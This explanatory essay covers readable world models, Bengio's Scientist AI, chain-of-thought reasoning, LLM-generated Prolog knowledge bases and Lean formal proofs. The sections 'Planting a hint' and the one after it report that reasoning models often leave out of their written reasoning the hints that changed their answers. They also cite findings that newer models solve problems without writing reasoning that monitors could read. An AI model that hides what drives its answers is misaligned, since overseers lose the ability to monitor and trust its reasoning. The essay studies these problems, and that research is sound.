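Ruthenis hoped to finish in three to five years, or sooner if AI systems took over the mathematics. AI systems now produce formal proofs of open problems, but they can't prove anything about the last two problems until somebody states them precisely.

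A researcher in program induction, the automatic discovery of programs from examples, commented that the agenda would require a revolution in that field. Its researchers have used neural networks and hierarchies of concepts for years, and the commenter couldn't see what advantage Ruthenis had over them, or even over Cyc. Ruthenis replied that breakthroughs often come from another field's tools, but chose to explain the specific advantage in private.

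Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, raised a different problem. A program could study endless details of the world, such as the wrinkles in shirts, and Byrnes thinks only a system with goals can tell which are worth learning. Ruthenis answered that people could direct the learning by choosing the data. The model also wouldn't need to contain every possible idea in advance. Most people have never thought of a triangular light bulb, but they can put the idea together as soon as someone asks.

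### Ten million nodes without names

Byrnes's main objection is that he expects any world model good enough for a highly capable AI system to contain millions of unlabelled concepts, whatever form it takes. He imagines one with 10 million numbered nodes and a billion connections, such as "node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with strength 0.16209". That connection might mean roughly that a certain brand of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody would know that. A plan would be a list of several thousand such numbers, and someone would have to work out whether it was dangerous.

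Checking the connections would take far more work than naming the nodes. If a person took one minute to name each node, 10 million nodes would take about 80 person-years, far less than Cyc's 2,000. Checking a billion connections at the same speed would take more than 8,000 person-years. Language models could do much of the naming, as they already do for features, but a reasoner uses the connections, and a wrong connection can lead to a wrong conclusion even when every name is right.

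The model would also keep changing. Byrnes estimates that a person consults and revises their picture of the world about five times a second, or 18,000 times an hour. If people had to approve each revision, the system would be far too slow to compete with one that nobody checked.

Ruthenis replied that automated search would do nearly all the work of building the model and putting it into readable form. People would only have to learn how the model was organised and look up the parts they needed. Another commenter cited a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, that powerful general predictors must be complex. Ruthenis accepted the theorem but pointed out that Wikipedia is also too complex for anyone to hold in mind, and people use it easily because they look up one article at a time.

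The comparison with Wikipedia works best when the answer is in one or two places. A long chain of readable steps can still be hard to follow, as Cyc's explanations in Project Halo were. Looking up individual entries also doesn't show that the whole model is free of dangerous mistakes. Researchers could measure how many entries a typical answer depends on. If that number stayed small as the model grew, Ruthenis's reply would be much stronger.

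A symbolic version of a network can also be far larger than the network. A decision tree can reproduce many networks exactly by checking which units are active and applying a simple formula for each combination. But 40 units have about a trillion possible combinations, and 300 units have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Not all of them can occur, but the tree may still be far too large to build or read.

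Ruthenis wants the algorithm that the network actually uses, not just any equivalent program. In the addition program, for example, two short formulas replaced a table of cases. For a network that recognises thousands of kinds of object, the actual algorithm may have no short form. Byrnes thinks an equivalent program with 5 million lines and a million meaningless variable names would be only a little easier to understand than the network.

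### The price of readability

Researchers can also try to make a network readable during training instead of translating it afterward. Training that only slightly favors readability leaves the network almost as hard to read as before, while favoring it strongly makes the network learn much less from the same amount of computing. When researchers trained language models with most of their connections set to zero, which makes their calculations easier to trace, training became roughly 100 to 1,000 times less efficient.

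One of those researchers considers that range too pessimistic, because the team had concentrated on making the method work at all. They doubt that the method will ever match ordinary training but think that even a fully readable GPT-3 would teach people a great deal about how intelligence works. Guide Labs' concept layer imposes a milder requirement and seemed to cause only a small, fixed loss, but it leaves most of the network's calculations unreadable.

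If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, Ruthenis's plan should avoid much of this loss in performance, because the readable structure would also be the most efficient one and looking for it would help training. Others expect a large loss. One researcher guessed, with great uncertainty, that a readable world model extracted from a future GPT-10 would be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6.

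People's time may be a tighter limit than computing power. A critic of the agenda argued that companies can buy more chips much faster than they can find people to make models readable, so unreadable models will keep improving faster until AI can do the research itself. Ruthenis thinks understanding a well-organised model would take a tiny fraction of the work that goes into building a larger language model, but nobody can check this without a well-organised model to study.

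### Readable statements with probabilities

The Scientist AI proposal keeps the neural network and makes readable only the statements that the network reasons about. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, leads the work at LawZero, a Montreal organisation he launched in June 2025. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), described a world model that would produce theories as logical statements, in ordinary or formal language, and a second part that would use them to calculate probabilities.

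*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version. A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. It can answer directly or use a second network, the Explainer, which suggests other statements that bear on the question. The Predictor then estimates how likely these are, works out the answer under different assumptions about them and averages the results.

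Suppose the question is whether *E. coli* caused a patient's meningitis, and the Explainer suggests the statement "the patient's immune defences are weak". Suppose also that the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.3, and gives *E. coli* a probability of 0.4 if the defences are weak and 0.05 if they aren't. The overall probability of *E. coli* is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155. A doctor could read the statement and reject it, just as they could reject a condition in one of MYCIN's rules. Unlike MYCIN's certainty factors, the Predictor's numbers are meant to be probabilities.

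Scientist AI would also need training data in a new form. Ordinary text mixes facts with opinions, lies and mistakes, and a language model learns to imitate all of them. A program would first rewrite most text as a record of who claimed what, where and when. "A website claimed in 2019 that this drug is harmless" can be true even if "this drug is harmless" is false. The Predictor would then have to estimate how likely the second statement is to be true from all the evidence, including how reliable such websites are. MYCIN did not make this distinction and treated whatever the doctor typed as the doctor's honest view.

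The main new result is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the probability of training a dangerous Predictor, one likely to cause serious harm even when a safety check blocks risky answers. The proof requires that training never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. It also assumes that dangerous Predictors are very rare among those that training could produce, because they would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If that took 40 independent wrong answers, each with a 50% chance, the probability would be about one in a trillion. But a network's mistakes often have a common cause, so they may not be independent. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous Predictors are very rare but have not measured how rare.

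The theorem doesn't cover misuse, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented it as support for an AI that can monitor, evaluate and block the models companies already use. The theorem supports that design, but it is not a test of a working system.

The theorem also leaves open how far people could trust the explanations. Someone could read the statement about immune defences and check the arithmetic, but the 0.3, 0.4 and 0.05 would still come from a network's activations. The Explainer's words might also encode something else, like the concept scores that contained hidden information about a bird's species. A simple test would be to reword a statement without changing its meaning and check whether the probabilities stay almost the same. The full design can't be tested yet because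 Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that rewrites the training data must do but have no finished algorithm for it.

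## Language models that write rules, reasoning and proofs

Readable concepts are hard to extract from a network's activations, but language models can write readable text. They can write out their reasoning before giving an answer, supply facts to an expert system, or write a proof that another program checks. How useful this text is depends on whether the written steps produce the answer, and on who can check them.

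### Working out an answer in words

A language model can use what it has already written. When a user asks for 17 × 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two to get 408. When it adds them, both partial results are already in its input, so its layers only have to do the addition. Researchers call writing out intermediate steps like these chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers now train models to write pages of it before answering a hard question.

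These steps can help produce the answer, which an explanation generated afterwards cannot. Researchers can test whether the model used a step by changing it and letting the model continue. If they replace 340 with 350 and the model answers 418, it used the written number. If it still answers 408, it either corrected the mistake or reached the answer another way. MYCIN could reach a conclusion only through its rules, but a language model's activations can carry information from the question to the answer without any of it appearing in the text.

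The computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, argues that chain-of-thought reasoning is also unreliable, because errors build up along the chain. If each step is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. An inference engine that applies "if A then B" and "if B then C" makes no such errors, however long the chain. But the calculation is too pessimistic for current models, which can go back and correct a step.

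d'Avila Garcez also cites experiments in which merely changing the naming convention in a problem greatly affected how well models reasoned. Replacing every medical term in MYCIN's rules with a random token would have left the consultation exactly as it was. A language model draws on what it has learned about a word like "immunosuppressed", including facts that nobody put in the question. The label therefore does some of the work, and a poor label can do harm.

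### Planting a hint

Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves something out. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions and never chooses C. The researchers ask the questions again with a note that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model switches to C on 40 of them. Only the note is new, so it probably caused most of the switches. If the model's reasoning mentions the note in 10 of those 40 cases, it is faithful about the hint 25% of the time. Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so careful researchers also account for switches that would have happened without the note.

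In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. These percentages may not apply to the much newer models that have replaced both.

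The hint test covers only one kind of omission, and an easy one, since a model can copy an answer without writing out any work. When a problem is too hard for a model to solve in its activations alone, the model has to write down intermediate results, which gives a reader a better chance of seeing what it is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go undetected, and warned that developers' choices could make the method stop working. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

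Sometimes it doesn't matter whether the reasoning is faithful. If every line of a calculation follows from the one before, the result is right, even if the model copied the answer from a hint and filled in the lines afterwards. Faithfulness matters most when the reader can't check the steps, as when a model recommends one of two drugs and gives a plausible reason for each step. One way to rely less on faithfulness is to have the model write something that another program can run or check.

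### An expert system for twelve cents

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had language models write the knowledge base of an expert system. They used Prolog, a logic programming language that reasons by backward chaining. Their program works as follows:

1. The user names a topic, such as Plato, and sets how many related concepts to ask for and how many rounds to run.
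2. The program asks a language model for related concepts and the relations between them, each with a short explanation.
3. It translates the reply into Prolog, removes duplicates and keeps the explanations as comments.
4. It repeats this for every new concept until it has finished the last round.
5. It checks that Prolog can read the resulting file.

If each request returns ten concepts and each concept gets its own request in the next round, a topic and one further round take 1 + 10 = 11 requests. These produce about 300 facts in 45 seconds, for about $0.12. A second further round brings the total to 111 requests and about 3,000 facts, for $1.20. Each fact costs about 0.04 cents, compared with an average of about $7 for an assertion in Cyc.

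To measure accuracy, the researchers generated files of nearly 300 lines on each of 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy. They checked ten random lines from each against encyclopedias and academic sources. Of the 250 lines from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two were wrong. One gave a malformed year in an entry on Thomas Aquinas, and the other was a relation that referred to itself. GPT-4.1 had one wrong line. With a sample of this size, Claude's true error rate could be as high as about 3%, or roughly 90 errors in a file of 3,000 facts.

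The test was also fairly easy. It used famous topics that many texts describe, such as Kafka and the First World War. Some lines were there only to make the Prolog program work and stated no facts about the topic. Others only declared that something was a concept or that two concepts were related, which is rarely false. By contrast, MYCIN's rules contained judgements that specialists had to supply.

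The files mostly contain facts and named relations, with few of the if-then rules that expert systems are known for. Here are two invented lines in the same form:

```
causes(industrialisation, urbanisation).
causes(urbanisation, overcrowding).
```

If a user asks what industrialisation causes, Prolog answers "urbanisation" and stops. To reach "overcrowding", it needs a rule for chaining causes together, where the symbol `:-` means "if":

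```
leads_to(X, Y) :- causes(X, Y).
leads_to(X, Z) :- causes(X, Y), leads_to(Y, Z).
```

Somebody has to write that rule and decide whether it is true, since two small effects in a chain may combine into one too small to count. Garrido-Merchán and Puente checked that Prolog could run 25 further files, but they only loaded each file and asked for one concept in it, so the check did not involve reasoning.

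They also used a program to compare 76 facts from four of the GPT-4.1 files with Wikidata, a public database. The program matched 36 and reported another 26 as contradictions, but people who checked those 26 found that 24 were false alarms, mostly because the program had looked up the wrong thing. For example, a reader would know that a line about Shakespeare means the play *Hamlet*, but the file contains only the label "Hamlet". The program matched it to the 1948 film and reported that Shakespeare was not the author. The remaining 14 facts were missing from Wikidata or of a kind the program couldn't look up. Of the 62 facts that could be settled, 60 were right.

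When Prolog answers a question from such a file, its explanation is faithful because, like the houseplant adviser, it prints the lines it used. An expert can read and correct those lines. But the explanation covers only Prolog's reasoning, not how the language model would have reached its own answer.

The knowledge acquisition bottleneck has moved from writing knowledge down to checking whether it is true, which is most of the work that remains. At a minute per fact, an expert would need 50 hours to check 3,000 facts that took eight minutes to generate. The expert would also have to notice missing facts, which is harder than spotting wrong ones.

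### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, a program can do much of the checking. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people leave it to software, most often Lean.

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. Lean's kernel, which does the final check, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, axioms (statements assumed without proof) or results it has already accepted. An inference engine has to search for a chain of rules that leads to the answer, while the kernel only has to check a chain it is given. It therefore doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or whether it was found by guessing.

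A Lean proof can look complete when it isn't. The keyword `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and an author can declare the difficult part as a new axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. A normal mathematical proof needs at most three standard ones. The guide puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-stakes cases, it recommends that a person write the statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement.

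After all these checks, users still have to trust Lean's logic and the kernel's code. They also have to trust that the statement in the trusted file means what they intended, which the kernel can't check.

### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a Lean proof of one of the longest theorems in mathematics, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group, and doing one after another always gives one of the 24. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

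The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof as about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, besides many misprints and small omissions. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, avoided it with a different argument.

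People had formalised large proofs before, but much more slowly. A Chinese news report, 韩 (2026), *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, gives figures for the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification, and for a Tsinghua University team that used AI to formalise it and three other theorems.

| Theorem | Who wrote the formal proof | Time | Lines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres | people | about 20 work-years | 500,000 | Hales |
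| Feit–Thompson theorem | 15 people | 6 years | not given | 韩 |
| Feit–Thompson and three others | AI with a small team | about 7 months | 994,000 | 韩 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI | 11 days | 13 million | Hales |
| Classification of finite simple groups | AI agents directed by staff | 24 days | 43.1 million | Axiom |

In early September, the Tsinghua team still thought a complete formal classification was a very long way off, but Axiom announced one within eight weeks.

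The number of lines overstates the difference because AI-written proofs tend to be long. Hales mentions one that was pruned from 500,000 lines to about 200,000. Work time is a better measure. Even if all 31 contributors listed by the classification project had worked on it for each of the 24 days, the total would be about three work-years, not counting the time the company had already spent on its agents. The Kepler conjecture took 20 work-years, although its proof is much shorter.

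The agents started from a proof that mathematicians had spent decades finding and writing down for other experts, whereas Cyc's staff had to work out for themselves what everybody knows. The result still shows that, for mathematics, turning experts' written knowledge into a form a machine can reason with is no longer the bottleneck.

The proofs can also be reused in later work, as the builders of expert systems had hoped their rules would be. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a second project, which turned a roughly 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into a library of about 16 million lines. Mathematicians and AI agents can import its definitions and theorems into new proofs.

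### When a name and a definition disagree

A definition in Lean has a human-readable name, but Lean's kernel doesn't check that the definition matches it. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a definition named `FermatsLastTheorem`. The definition states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem is about positive integers. The name is a wishful mnemonic of the kind Drew McDermott complained about in 1976.

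People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. If someone accidentally defined "simple group" so that no group could qualify, Lean would accept a very short proof that all simple groups are on the list, or that they have any other property.

Some published proofs establish less than a reader might assume. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026. According to Xena, in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code covers only one corollary.

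The proof people read may also differ from the one Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which give −1 at x = 0, where the original expression gives 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted "the proof" might think the written version was sound.

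Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in OpenAI's paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, and the closest one in the Lean code needs five. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the Lean proof establishes the theorem even if it is. But a mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem is true will read the paper, and Lean has not checked the paper's argument. This resembles unfaithful reasoning in a chatbot, except that here the result is certain and only the readable account is in doubt.

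People can trust the classification only if somebody has read its definitions. Xena reports that the file with the final statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. That is about one line for every 7,700 in the whole proof, so reading them is manageable. Yet by mid-November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

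The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. If one of the sporadic groups had the wrong definition, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and nobody could prove the list complete. The proof could still succeed if a definition were too broad, because extra groups don't make the list harder to prove complete.

Another way to test a definition is to prove known facts about it. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds eight of the infinite families and 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, and proves that each group is simple and has the right number of elements. Someone could then prove that these groups match Axiom's. A definition that passes many such tests is very unlikely to be wrong, but a person has to choose the tests.

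People can learn to do this kind of reading. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor think reading Lean takes much less time than writing it. They recommend a game in which a language model writes two versions of a theorem, one with a subtle mistake, and the players have to find the mistake.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI's role but think a rushed attempt to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. For example, a poor definition in a shared library would affect every later proof that used it.

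### A compromised host in Lean

Everyday concepts can be written in Lean too. Here are two of MYCIN's rules about J. Smith, with the lines that introduce the terms left out:

```
axiom rule343 : ∀ p, ¬ CompromisedHost p → ¬ Immunosuppressed p
axiom rule395 : ∀ p, ¬ Immunosuppressed p → ¬ OnCorticosteroids p

theorem no_steroids : ∀ p, ¬ CompromisedHost p → ¬ OnCorticosteroids p :=
  fun p h => rule395 p (rule343 p h)
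```

The symbol ¬ means "not", and p stands for any patient. The theorem is that a patient who is not a compromised host is not taking corticosteroids, and its proof applies Rule 343 and then Rule 395. Lean would accept the proof. But as in MYCIN, the conclusion is false if a doctor wrongly answers that a patient on corticosteroids is not a compromised host. On request, Lean would list both rules among the theorem's axioms. A doctor could see from the list which assumptions to question, but not whether they are true.

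The classification of finite simple groups needs no such axioms about the world. Mathematicians define a simple group in terms of groups, and groups in terms of sets and operations, until they reach the foundations. If someone replaced the name "simple group" with G07 throughout, a mathematician could still work out its meaning from the definition. The code above doesn't define "CompromisedHost", so if someone renamed it G88, nobody could recover its meaning from the two rules.

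A doctor could define a compromised host as anyone with a white blood cell count below a certain level or taking a drug on a certain list. That definition would be exact, but it wouldn't quite match what doctors mean. It would leave out a patient just above the cut-off and anyone taking a drug newer than the list. "Chair" is even harder to define. Defining it as a seat for one person with legs and a back excludes beanbag chairs and includes a child's car seat with folding legs. Each repair creates new exceptions, and the checker can't test whether a repair has brought the definition closer to what people mean.

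Everyday problems often have an exact part that a program can reason about and an inexact part that it can't. d'Avila Garcez discusses a network that learns from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller. Once somebody has extracted the rule that if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z, a program can apply it correctly to any number of towers. The program still needs the network to recognise the towers and compare their heights. d'Avila Garcez notes that such rules describe the network, and that describing the real world is much harder.

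The difference also affects how much work people have to do. When an agent writes a wrong step in a proof, Lean rejects it, and the agent can keep trying without supervision. This let a few dozen people supervise 43 million lines. Prolog, by contrast, will load a language model's false statement about the causes of a war just as it loads a true one. Finding the mistake takes a person, a reliable database or an observation of the world, and each of these is slower than Lean's check or covers less.

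In some practical fields, only part of the work can be checked formally. Computer programs are as exact as mathematics, so people can prove things about them, provided somebody has correctly stated what they should do. US tax law sets exact limits on many deductions, but it allows a deduction for a meal with a client only if the meal was not lavish. A checker could verify the calculation on a tax return, but only after someone had decided whether a $300 dinner counted as lavish.
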